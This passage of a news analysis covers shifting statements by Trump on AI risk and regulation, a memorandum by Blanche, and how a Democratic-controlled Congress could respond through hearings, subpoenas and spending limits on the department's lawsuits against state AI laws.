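Trump's own statements have shifted back and forth. On September 14, 2026, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Blanche's memorandum is fairly consistent with all three statements.

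Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January. They could pass an AI bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The 99–1 vote on state laws suggests many Republicans might support keeping the states' powers, but voting for new federal duties would be a much bigger step.

Democrats can hold hearings without Trump's signature. A committee could subpoena the records on the department's lawsuits against states and call Blanche to explain how the department picks its AI cases. Congress also controls the department's budget and could try to bar it from spending money on those lawsuits. Congress has used annual spending laws in a similar way since 2014 to stop the department from interfering with state medical marijuana programs.
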